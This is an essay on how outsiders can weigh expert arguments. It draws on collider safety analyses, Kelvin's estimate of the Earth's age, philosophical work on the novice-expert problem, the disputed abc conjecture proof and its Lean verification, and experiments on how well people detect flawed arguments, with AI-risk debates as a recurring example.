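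Disputes about AI can depend more on this starting probability than on the arguments. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Logan Zoellner starts from a prediction market's 13% probability of doom. Zoellner ignores the arguments that list many unsupported claims, and counts the remaining weak ones together as one bit of evidence because most of them restate one another. One bit doubles the odds, which raises 13% to 23%, not the 30% that Zoellner reports. A commenter replies that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete, and starts from about 50% because no species has ever designed something smarter than itself. The same bit of evidence would raise 50% to 67%. Zoellner and the commenter largely agree that the existing arguments for doom are poor, and disagree mostly about how likely doom is without them.

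### Flaws in arguments for safety

When an argument concludes that something is safe, a flaw in it can raise the probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is seriously flawed.

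Doubt about an argument moves credence towards $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$, which can raise or lower the probability assigned to disaster. When a report's figure is very close to zero, doubt almost always raises it, because almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, doubt almost always lowers a figure very close to 1.

Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence on how often published arguments fail. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Since a paper can have a serious flaw that nobody notices, Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. An observer who finds no flaw in an argument should therefore still keep $P(S)$ below 1.

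Their main examples are particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential safety analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the probability of this below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider could be safe even if the argument was wrong, so this is not a 0.3% chance of disaster. But if the chance of disaster given an error was more than about 1 in 1.5 million, the risk from a mistaken analysis would exceed the published estimate.

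The safety case for this collider did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for the flaw, they found that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

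### Several arguments for one conclusion

When a conclusion has several arguments behind it, the damage from refuting one depends on how they are connected.

Suppose the surgeon has two arguments for operating, each with an even chance of being sound, and surgery has a 0.1 chance of being right if neither is sound. If the arguments are independent, there is a 0.75 chance that at least one is sound, and the patient's credence that surgery is right is about 0.78. Refuting one argument lowers it to 0.55. Now suppose that both arguments need the premise that the tear causes the pain, and that they have no other weakness. The second argument then adds nothing to the first, so the patient's credence starts at 0.55. If the premise turns out to be false, both arguments fail and his credence drops to 0.1. An observer who counts arguments without looking for shared premises will overestimate the probability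 that surgery is right before the refutation, and may think afterwards that one of the two arguments still stands.

The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, shows how to build a case that can survive the loss of a part. The worry was that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to Ord and colleagues, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

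1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate rapidly.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would also have to shed its electric charge quickly to be dangerous when black holes made by cosmic rays are harmless. Current physics suggests that it could not do both.
3. If it could, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that destroyed stars which astronomers can still see.

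Ord and colleagues think that the three arguments combined are significantly stronger than any one alone, but still not strong enough to settle the question. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. Some arithmetic supports the objection. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail with a probability of one in a billion. Someone could then justify a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$ only if disaster would be almost impossible even if all three failed.

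By contrast, each step added to a chain gives the argument another chance to fail. If an argument has ten required steps and each has a 0.9 chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole chain has only a 0.35 chance of holding. This is why Zoellner wants arguments that fit into a sentence or two. Some replies to the post point out that length is a poor guide to the number of required steps. Many sentences in a long argument only explain a point or add detail, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A short argument may also leave most of its premises unstated, which doesn't make them more likely to be true.

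The effect of a failed step also depends on whether the chain consists of reasons or events. Suppose a surgeon predicts that a patient will have surgery in January, recover by March, and run a marathon in May. If running in May requires recovering by March, and he doesn't recover by then, he won't run the marathon. But if a step in the surgeon's argument for surgery fails, surgery may still be the right treatment for some other reason, and the probability that it is right is $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$.

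### When bad arguments count against a conclusion

A bad argument can be evidence against its conclusion if it is the best that able people have managed to find. Suppose that able advocates of a claim would have found a good argument with probability 0.7 if the claim were true, and with probability 0.2 if it were false, since some false claims have convincing arguments. They would then fail to find one with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. An observer who started at even odds and learned that they had found none should lower his credence to

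$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.8} \approx 0.27.$$

The lack of a good argument is the evidence against the conclusion here. The number of bad arguments hardly matters, because any popular claim attracts careless defenders whether or not it is true.

An observer should also check whether the other side has found a good argument. If the claim's opponents had the same chance of finding one for their own view and also failed, the two failures cancel out and his probability for the claim returns to 50%. So he cannot fairly treat the weakness of the arguments for an AI catastrophe as evidence of safety unless he has also looked for good arguments that AI will be safe.

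The fall to 27% depends on the gap between 0.7 and 0.2, and that gap can be much smaller. If few people have searched, the probability that they would have found a good argument might be 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Their failure to find one would then lower the observer's credence only from 50% to 49%. The same applies if experts have searched for years but the observer has read only two newspaper interviews, because he knows only that he hasn't found a good argument himself.

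A young field is a similar case, since people may not have had time to develop the arguments on either side. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses "fast take-off", the idea that AI would advance very rapidly once it reached a certain level. It argues that being very confident in this idea would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and its supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When people later published arguments for a slow take-off, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to that view. The earlier lack of a good published argument for a slow take-off was therefore poor evidence that nobody would find one.

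The inference also fails when the evidence is hard to put into words. An experienced surgeon may struggle to give a good argument for her sense of what is causing a patient's pain, even when she is right, so the patient learns very little from her failure to give one.

### Whether the arguer's standing still matters

If an observer already has an expert's whole argument, he may no longer need to know that she is an expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give equally good and complete technical arguments, and the listener can understand them and check the references, he should trust the geologist only slightly more, if at all.

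Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night makes no difference, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, true claims tend to have good arguments, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. So once the observer knows the argument fully,

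$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert's belief}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument}).$$

If this holds, and the surgeon's belief depends entirely on an argument that the patient has understood and found to be flawed, her reputation gives him no further reason to agree with her. Neither do the reputations of any colleagues who believe her conclusion because of the same argument.

Yudkowsky accepts that the equation never holds exactly. An expert is more likely than an amateur to know of evidence against a claim, so she is less likely to make an argument that such evidence would defeat. Judging how strong a step is can also require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. In a comment below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson adds that people rarely see a full technical case, and that the arguments someone presents are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky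 agrees, but thinks that people who can partly evaluate the arguments usually defer too much, and that they would be wiser as a rule to rely more on argument. A later commenter thinks the opposite mistake is common today, when popular cranks persuade audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical points.

Hanson's reply matters most after a refutation. If the surgeon has seen evidence in her patients that her stated argument doesn't include, then surgery is more likely to be right than the patient would estimate from general success rates, and he should raise $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$. Her continued confidence alone does not show that she has such evidence, because a stubborn surgeon would be just as confident without it.

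### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In the nineteenth century, many geologists assumed that the Earth had existed for a practically unlimited time. Lord Kelvin, whom many of his contemporaries considered the greatest physicist of the age, thought physics ruled this out.

He imagined that the Earth began at a uniform high temperature and then lost heat through its surface. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the present rise reveals how long the cooling has lasted:

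$$t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}.$$

Here $t$ is the age, $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $G$ is the rise in temperature with depth near the surface, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. The earth scientists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter give Kelvin's figures in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (GSA Today, 2007). Kelvin used a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of about 36°C per kilometre, and calculated an age of 96 million years. He set limits of 24 million and 400 million years to allow for uncertainty in the measurements.

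The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than eleven times Kelvin's upper limit. His limits allowed for errors in the quantities he put into the formula, but they assumed that the formula described the Earth, so they were conditional on his argument being sound. He grew more confident with time, and by the late 1890s he said that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old and probably much nearer 20. In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin objected to the certainty of Kelvin's language, which included the phrases "certain truth" and "sure assumption".

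John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, published his criticism in *Nature* in January 1895. He thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions. Kelvin had assumed that heat moved through the Earth only by conduction, and equally well at every depth. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, American Scientist, 2007) compares Kelvin's Earth to a roast turkey in a freezer, which cools from the outside in. Perry's Earth was more like a bottle of hot cider, in which the circulating liquid keeps bringing heat to the glass, so the temperature just inside the surface stays high for much longer. The measured temperatures would fit any age up to two or three billion years if the Earth had a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick and a freely circulating interior.

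According to Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, Perry thought it highly probable that the Earth's interior conducted heat better than Kelvin had assumed, but claimed only that this was possible, and that Kelvin therefore had no right to set a maximum age. Peter Guthrie Tait, Kelvin's ally, asked why anyone should prefer Perry's conditions when there were no data to test either set. That would have been a good answer if Perry had been proposing an age of his own, but it did not restore Kelvin's limit, which held only if the other possibilities were false.

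In his published reply, which survives as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin answered only part of the criticism. Perry had suggested that rock conducts heat better as it gets hotter. Kelvin fairly refuted this by citing experiments in which the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed and that of rock salt, quartz and anhydrite fell. But he did not address Perry's argument that the interior was partly fluid and could carry heat by circulating.

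Kelvin conceded, according to Burchfield, that underground heat alone might allow the Earth to be 4 billion years old, but he fell back on a separate argument about the Sun. Gravity was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy that physicists knew of, and Kelvin had calculated that it could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. Perry questioned this argument too, but nobody could yet name the missing source of energy. An observer in 1895 who fully accepted the criticism about heat flow therefore still had a serious reason to believe in a young Earth. The solar argument was wrong because nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Kelvin had grown more confident because his two estimates agreed, but both were far too low, for different reasons.

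Kelvin's main error in estimating the Earth's age was to neglect ways of moving heat other than conduction, as Stevenson (2010) says in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*. Many accounts, including the one by Ord and colleagues, instead attribute his mistake to not knowing that radioactive decay produces heat. England, Molnar and Richter show in GSA Today that adding this heat to his calculation would hardly have changed the answer. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from roughly the outer 100 kilometres, and the radioactive material there releases too little. So Kelvin's premise that there was no undiscovered source of heat was false but not essential to his estimate. His contemporaries could question the more damaging premise, that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, and Perry did so eight years before anyone showed that radioactivity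 releases heat.

Perry's criticism made ages of billions of years physically possible again, but it did not show that the geologists were right, either. By then most of them had stopped assuming that the Earth's past was unlimited. Archibald Geikie, a leading geologist quoted in the newspaper item *Geological Time*, wrote that they had been disposed to accept Kelvin's 100 million years and objected when physicists kept cutting it down. Even 100 million years was too low by a factor of about 45. William McGee, an American geologist, had given a best estimate of 6 billion years in 1893, but his limits ran from 10 million to 5 trillion, so he could hardly claim to have measured the age. Evidence that the Earth was billions of years old came from measuring radioactive decay in rocks, which within a few years of 1904 had raised its known age to about 2 billion years.

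## Whether someone who knows less than the experts can judge their arguments

Perry could question Kelvin's assumptions because he was an engineer and understood how heat moves. Most people choosing between experts are more like the patient with the painful knee, who cannot check most of what either doctor tells him. He can still look for a flaw in the parts of their arguments he can check, or watch how the doctors argue and infer which of them knows more.

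### What an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the observer cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the observer may be able to check it. For the patient, "Tears of this kind never heal" is esoteric, while "Your pain began after you fell in May" is exoteric, and he can judge it better than the surgeon can.

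Goldman notes that a statement can be esoteric, or impossible for a novice to check, for two reasons. A patient who hears about "a signal in the posterior horn of the meniscus" may not understand the surgeon's claim. If she explains that the back of his cartilage looks torn, he understands the claim but still can't read the scan to check it. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric, or checkable by a novice, over time. The patient can't check "You will be running by the summer" in January, when he has to choose his treatment, but he can by July.

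Direct assessment means checking an argument's premises and steps oneself. Goldman thinks a novice can rarely come to accept an expert's conclusion this way, because the novice cannot check many of the premises and is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

Rejecting an argument takes less knowledge than accepting it, though. To accept the surgeon's argument directly, the patient would have to check every essential premise and every step, but a single bad one is enough to show that the argument fails as she stated it. He can find one without knowing anything about knees in these situations:

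- The false premise is exoteric. The surgeon says that the tear must be causing the pain because the pain began after the fall in May, and the patient remembers limping in March.
- The logic fails whatever the technical words mean. She says that torn cartilage always shows up as a white line, that his scan has a white line, and that his cartilage is therefore torn. He can see that something else might also produce white lines.
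- She contradicts herself. On Monday she says that a scan can't show whether a tear hurts, and on Friday she says that the scan proves that his does. He may not know which statement is false, but an argument that needs both of them fails.

None of this shows that the flaw is fatal, because the surgeon may be able to repair her argument with a premise that the patient can't check. For example, she could reply that only a tear produces a white line in that place, which would make her argument valid. So when the patient finds a flaw, he should ask her about it before he dismisses her. He also shouldn't conclude that the other doctor is right, since that doctor's argument may have a worse flaw in a part he can't follow.

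Outsiders should be especially cautious when a dispute has lasted a long time. If any careful reader could see a fatal flaw in a well-known argument, the experts on the other side would probably have pointed it out years ago, and the argument's defenders would have had to repair it or give it up. An outsider who thinks he has found such a flaw should first look for a published reply.

### Judging the experts by how they argue

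In indirect assessment, the listener judges the experts by how they perform in debate, without checking their premises. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent presents, while he never manages to rebut hers. The listener can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but one good explanation for the difference is that she knows more about the subject or reasons about it better. A listener who accepts that explanation can then infer that she is more likely to be right. Either step can fail, and Goldman calls this sort of superiority a non-conclusive indicator of expertise.

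Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a further sign, since they suggest that the speaker has already thought about the objections, but he considers this sign much weaker. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, so he calls the use of indirect assessment "a very delicate matter". He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially bad guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in courtrooms.

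How much an observer should learn from a debate depends on how often a mistaken expert would have won it. Suppose that experts who are right win 40% of their debates by leaving their opponent without an answer, and that experts who are wrong win only 10% this way. A patient who started at even odds and then saw the surgeon win should put the chance that she is right at 80%. Now suppose that half of the experts who are wrong have trained in debate, which raises their rate to 40% too. Mistaken experts would then win 25% of the time overall, and the patient's estimate should be only 62%. If all of them had the training, his estimate should stay at 50%.

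The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust by assessing their expertise, their honesty and what she calls their epistemic responsibility. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Signs of dishonesty include misleading statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being accountable to other inquirers, so scientists count as less trustworthy if they avoid peer review or take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts.

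One of Anderson's signs of irresponsibility is "dialogic irrationality", which she defines as "continuing to repeat claims after they have been publicly refuted by others" and giving no answer to the objections. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist responds by describing a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. When the denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the objection.

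The test is easy to pass, even with a false reply. Anderson points out that the denier could have replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. This would be false, but it would have the form of a rational response, so the listener could no longer fault him for dialogic irrationality. She also restricts the test to cases where an outsider can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other, since scientists can't answer every proposed theory.

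Her definition is also difficult to apply because it refers to claims that others have "refuted", and whether an objection refutes a claim is often an esoteric question. The listener can observe only that someone raised an objection and got no answer. This is enough in the whale case, because the fossils are so obviously relevant to the claim. But in a technical dispute, an expert may ignore an objection because everyone in the field knows that it is mistaken.

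The test works fairly well on Kelvin's dispute with Perry. Kelvin answered Perry's point about the conductivity of hot rock but not his point about a partly fluid interior. A reader in 1895 who listed each objection and looked for a reply would have found this gap in the more eminent man's case, even if the reader couldn't solve the equations.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent. She doesn't offer her criteria as a way to pick a winner while a field is still divided. She applies them to climate change, where one survey of the scientific literature found that 75% of papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Superintelligence has no such consensus, so an observer who followed Anderson's advice would not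 choose a side.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that criteria like these fail when novices most need them. An expert who can answer every objection shows that he knows the debate and is good with words, but so can a spokesman paid by an industry to spread doubt. Levy therefore expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He thinks disputes over climate change very likely persist partly because both sides appear to have good arguments and replies.

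Asking whether the replies are any good doesn't help the observer look beyond a polished performance, as the philosopher Thomas Grundmann explains in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*. If laypeople simply count objections and answers, a quack may do as well as a competent expert or even better. To count only good objections and correct answers, they probably need to be experts already.

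Levy finds the same problem in the other ways of choosing between experts. All scientists rely on colleagues, for example, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when this reliance is so heavy that their agreement is no longer good evidence. Track records can be hard to interpret even in simple cases. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In long-running disputes, both sides usually include people with excellent credentials.

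Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges questions outside her own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in how viruses evolve, for instance, usually lacks the competence to decide whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. Trespassing experts are typically far less reliable than the experts in the field they enter. A novice who decides between two experts does something very similar with less preparation, so Levy thinks the novice's verdict is at least as unreliable as theirs. A novice who knows he reached his verdict this way has a reason to distrust it.

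According to Levy, people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. A patient who trusts a university hospital also trusts its surgeons. Someone who trusts an unreliable institution also trusts its experts, and he may check their credentials just as carefully. Better criteria wouldn't help him, so Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

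Levy gives no measurements to support his prediction about debaters. The prediction is most plausible for live debates, where a speaker has seconds to reply. In a written exchange that lasts for months, a slow but competent expert has time to find the answer or ask a colleague. Training in debate can explain why someone always has a reply, but not why an opponent would leave a specific objection unanswered for years. An observer should therefore learn little from fluent answers and rather more from a continuing failure to answer. Levy partly allows for this, since he accepts that a debate can expose people who know little about the subject.

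He makes a more important concession in a footnote. Deciding between two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the person deciding can build on what the experts agree about and trust them on which matters are central. Suppose both doctors tell the patient that everything depends on whether the tear causes his pain, and that a particular examination would show this. The patient can ask for the examination without understanding it, and see what both doctors say about the result. If one of them rejects the examination only after it has gone against her, he has learned something about her that debating skill can't easily hide.

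How experts conduct themselves in argument may be a better guide for a non-expert than who sounds more convincing. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, defend such conduct as a key indicator of whether an expert is trustworthy, and propose that experts should make public discussion easier. A doctor does this when she tells a patient which finding would change her mind. A charming doctor could fake openness, but if she names a finding in advance, she risks having to admit that she was wrong. This test depends on the experts agreeing about what would settle the question, and they may not if they disagree about everything else.

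### Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to readers

On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging both sides' arguments directly, which Levy thinks a novice cannot do. They think that the quality of the arguments "mostly speaks for itself", and that any explanation of why the experts still disagree should be an afterthought.

The advice gets some support from their view that the lack of consensus is a sign that AI is technically immature. They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, they suppose, would almost all have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. If the field is that immature, AI experts have less settled knowledge about superintelligence than surgeons have about knees, so a careful reader is at less of a disadvantage. Many of the arguments are also in ordinary language. But in an immature field the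 reader has fewer ways to discover that he has judged badly, and Levy would ask how a novice can expect to settle a question that still divides the experts.

Anyone who claims that the quality of an argument is mostly easy to see must also explain why experts who know the arguments remain divided. Either many of these experts are missing something easy to see, or it is harder to see than claimed. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that self-interest or habit stops their opponents from seeing it, but their opponents can say the same about them, and a novice has no obvious way to tell which accusation is true.

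Readers should also be wary of judging a debate from one side's account of it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which physicists grow nuclear bombs that they don't understand. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn of deadly radiation and ask people to examine their arguments, and the rest answer that this sounds ridiculous and that somebody is always predicting doom. The second group loses the exchange badly, but Yudkowsky and Soares wrote its arguments, just as Anderson wrote those of her evolution denier. To apply Goldman's or Anderson's signs fairly, an observer has to read what the real opponents wrote.

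An ordinary reader can directly catch claims that go further than their support. For example, a reader doesn't need to know how to train an AI system to see the gap between "could" and "would" in Omohundro's argument about drives, because it is a matter of logic once someone has set the two claims side by side. But whether present training methods will produce dangerous goals is an esoteric question, which the reader can't answer by reading more carefully and the experts haven't settled.

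### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

A long quarrel in mathematics is a hard test for all these methods, because hardly anyone can follow the argument. The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers with no common factor for which $a + b = c$. Multiply together the different prime numbers that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$, using each only once, and call the result $r$. Usually $r$ is larger than $c$. For $3 + 5 = 8$, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $r$ is 30. In rare cases $r$ is smaller, as with $5 + 27 = 32$, where $r$ is again 30. The conjecture says that $c$ exceeds $r$ by a large margin only in exceptional cases. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon$ greater than 0, only finitely many such sums have

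$$c > r^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

An outsider can understand this statement but can't tell whether it is true. The claimed proof is esoteric in the stronger sense that he doesn't know what most of its statements mean. On 30 August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website that set out a new "inter-universal Teichmüller theory" and claimed to prove the conjecture with it. Most mathematicians were novices here as well. According to Asahi Shimbun's *ABC予想証明、異例の長期検証 数学者も「理解不能」*, most readers couldn't grasp even the outline, because the papers were full of Mochizuki's own terms and symbols. Joseph Oesterlé, one of the two mathematicians who had proposed the conjecture, said that he could not understand them.

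In 2012 an outsider had no good reason to take a side, because nobody had confirmed the proof or found an error in it. The silence of experts who couldn't read it was not evidence against it. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement fits this stage well.

In 2018 the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote a manuscript arguing that Mochizuki's proof breaks down at a step called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's theory keeps apart many copies of objects that are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, like two chessboards with the same position on them. Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating copies as the same object, and concluded that the argument then no longer gives the inequality that the proof needs. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and simplified away what makes it work, and he has not changed his mind. Mochizuki (2025),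 in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, discusses the objections as "mathematical misunderstandings" and includes a section on treating copies as the same object.

An outsider can follow the logic of this exchange to some extent. A simplified version of the proof can fail while the full version works, so Scholze and Stix's argument works only if they left out nothing essential. Mochizuki's defenders also have a gap in their argument. *Mochizuki's proof gets officially published* (2020), an angry blog post on his side, points out that physicists often use intermediate quantities that depend on an arbitrary choice of description, which does no harm if the final result doesn't depend on that choice. The comparison may show that keeping copies apart is legitimate, but not that doing so yields Corollary 3.12. The same post expresses uncertainty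 about whether the proof is correct. So an outsider can see that the dispute depends on whether the details Scholze and Stix removed make a difference, but can't decide whether they do.

Indirect signs from the exchange itself don't settle the disagreement either. Each side responded to the other's specific point, so neither is guilty of dialogic irrationality, and each says the other has misunderstood. The reactions of other specialists are more useful. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist, had spent considerable effort over several years trying to verify the proof. He said in 2020 that opinion in the community had not changed much since 2018, according to *Latest on abc*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog. His view counts for more than that of a mathematician who defers to Scholze, because he had studied the papers himself. About ten people could understand the theory, according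 to Asahi Shimbun. Go Yamashita, who wrote a 294-page account of the proof and says he understands it, also works with Mochizuki, so his agreement is not fully independent.

A published proof should also let trained readers check each step. A surgeon can be right about a knee without being able to explain why, but a proof fails its purpose if capable specialists cannot follow it after years of trying. From 2018 on, an outsider could therefore justifiably believe that Mochizuki had not established the abc conjecture, but could not justifiably be certain that the step was beyond repair. The outsider also didn't have much reason to become less confident in the conjecture itself, which may well be true even if this proof fails.

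In April 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's own research institute announced that it would publish the papers. Asahi Shimbun reported that the checking was over and the proof had been confirmed. According to *Latest on abc*, *Nature* reported that some experts thought Mochizuki had failed to fix a fatal flaw, and quoted Scholze as saying that his judgement had not changed in any way. Two people who each relied on a respectable publication could have come away with opposite beliefs, which is the situation Levy describes.

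A journal's acceptance of a proof is normally good evidence that the proof is correct. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that even mathematicians depend on journals and colleagues they trust, since nobody can verify every result they need. But acceptance is weaker evidence when the journal is more likely to publish a flawed proof. Mochizuki was chief editor of the journal that accepted his proof, and two of his colleagues at the institute announced the acceptance. Even if he took no part in the decision, an outsider who knew these facts, and knew that the critics stood by their objection, should have become only slightly more confident in the proof.

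### Checking the proof by computer

Mathematicians can now check a proof by computer. They write every definition and step in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A successful check would make an esoteric question nearly exoteric, because an outsider who can't follow the proof could still learn that it had passed independent checks, much as he can see an eclipse he couldn't have predicted. Someone competent would still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the abc conjecture, but the conjecture is short and many mathematicians could do that.

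Two groups are working on Mochizuki's theory. On 31 March 2026 the ZEN Mathematics Center (2026), a Japanese research institute, announced Project LANA with partners at Utrecht University and the University of Alberta. One of the project's aims is to verify the theory in Lean. The center's notice *Project LANA* (2026) links to an interim report dated July. In a statement headed *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, the center says it will continue its examination, clarify the remaining points of contention and stay in dialogue with Mochizuki.

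Mochizuki has his own Lean project with Yamashita and others. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) calls his April account a preliminary progress report. It includes "skeletal" code for the step from an earlier statement, numbered 3.11.5, to Corollary 3.12. This is the right step to work on because Scholze and Stix dispute Corollary 3.12, but parts of the code still have to be filled in. Even complete code for this step would show only that the corollary follows from the earlier statement, and somebody would still have to prove that statement.

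An outsider therefore has much the same reason to regard the abc conjecture as unproved in 2026 as he had in 2018. He shouldn't treat the unfinished computer check as evidence of an error, because translating a long theory into Lean takes years even when the theory is sound. If either group completes the translation and independent checkers accept it, he should believe the conjecture, whatever he thought of the earlier debate. If the work shows that a premise is missing, Mochizuki and his critics will at least know exactly which premise he has to supply.

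On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. After one day, an outsider therefore had better grounds for accepting this proof, which no human had read, than he has for accepting Mochizuki's after fourteen years.

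This remedy works for mathematics because a proof needs only definitions, axioms and logic. If the surgeon wrote her argument in Lean, the kernel could check whether her conclusion follows from her premises, but not whether her premises about the knee are true.

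## Experiments on how well people detect bad arguments

Levy predicted that novices would judge experts' arguments badly, but he offered no measurements. Psychologists have measured parts of this task, including how often people notice a planted flaw and how much harder they look for faults in evidence they dislike. AI researchers have tested whether people judge better when two well-informed opponents argue in front of them.

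### Noticing a planted flaw

Von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2016) directly tested how well people detect bad arguments in *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts*. They gave two texts about smoking to 20 first-year psychology students and 20 scientists, who were psychologists with a doctorate or close to one. The researchers had deliberately put flawed reasoning in five of each text's 22 statements. One flawed statement was circular (some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it). Others contained a contradiction, a false choice between two options, an example that didn't fit or a generalisation that went too far. The participants had to judge the reasoning and ignore their own opinions about smoking.

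The students recognised 58% of the weak arguments and the scientists 76%. The students correctly accepted 81% of the sound arguments and the scientists 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups found it harder to name the type of fallacy, which the students did correctly 39% of the time and the scientists 60%.

Someone who believes he has found a flaw needs to know how often such beliefs are correct. The students rejected 19% of the sound arguments, and there were many more sound arguments than weak ones. At these rates, a student reading one of the texts would reject about three weak arguments and about three sound ones, so only about 47% of the flaws he thought he had found would be real. For a scientist, the figure would be about 60%. If half of the arguments had been weak, the figures would be 75% for students and 84% for scientists. An observer should therefore be less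 confident that he has found a flaw when the text's writers are careful, because they make fewer mistakes.

Von der Mühlen and colleagues also asked the participants to think aloud. Scientists checked whether the reason supported the claim in 47% of their judgements, and students in only 12%. Students more often relied on intuition, saying, for example, that a statement just didn't sound plausible. When participants checked the link between reason and claim, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 75% when they didn't. The scientists also took longer, about 34 seconds per statement compared with 24 for the students.

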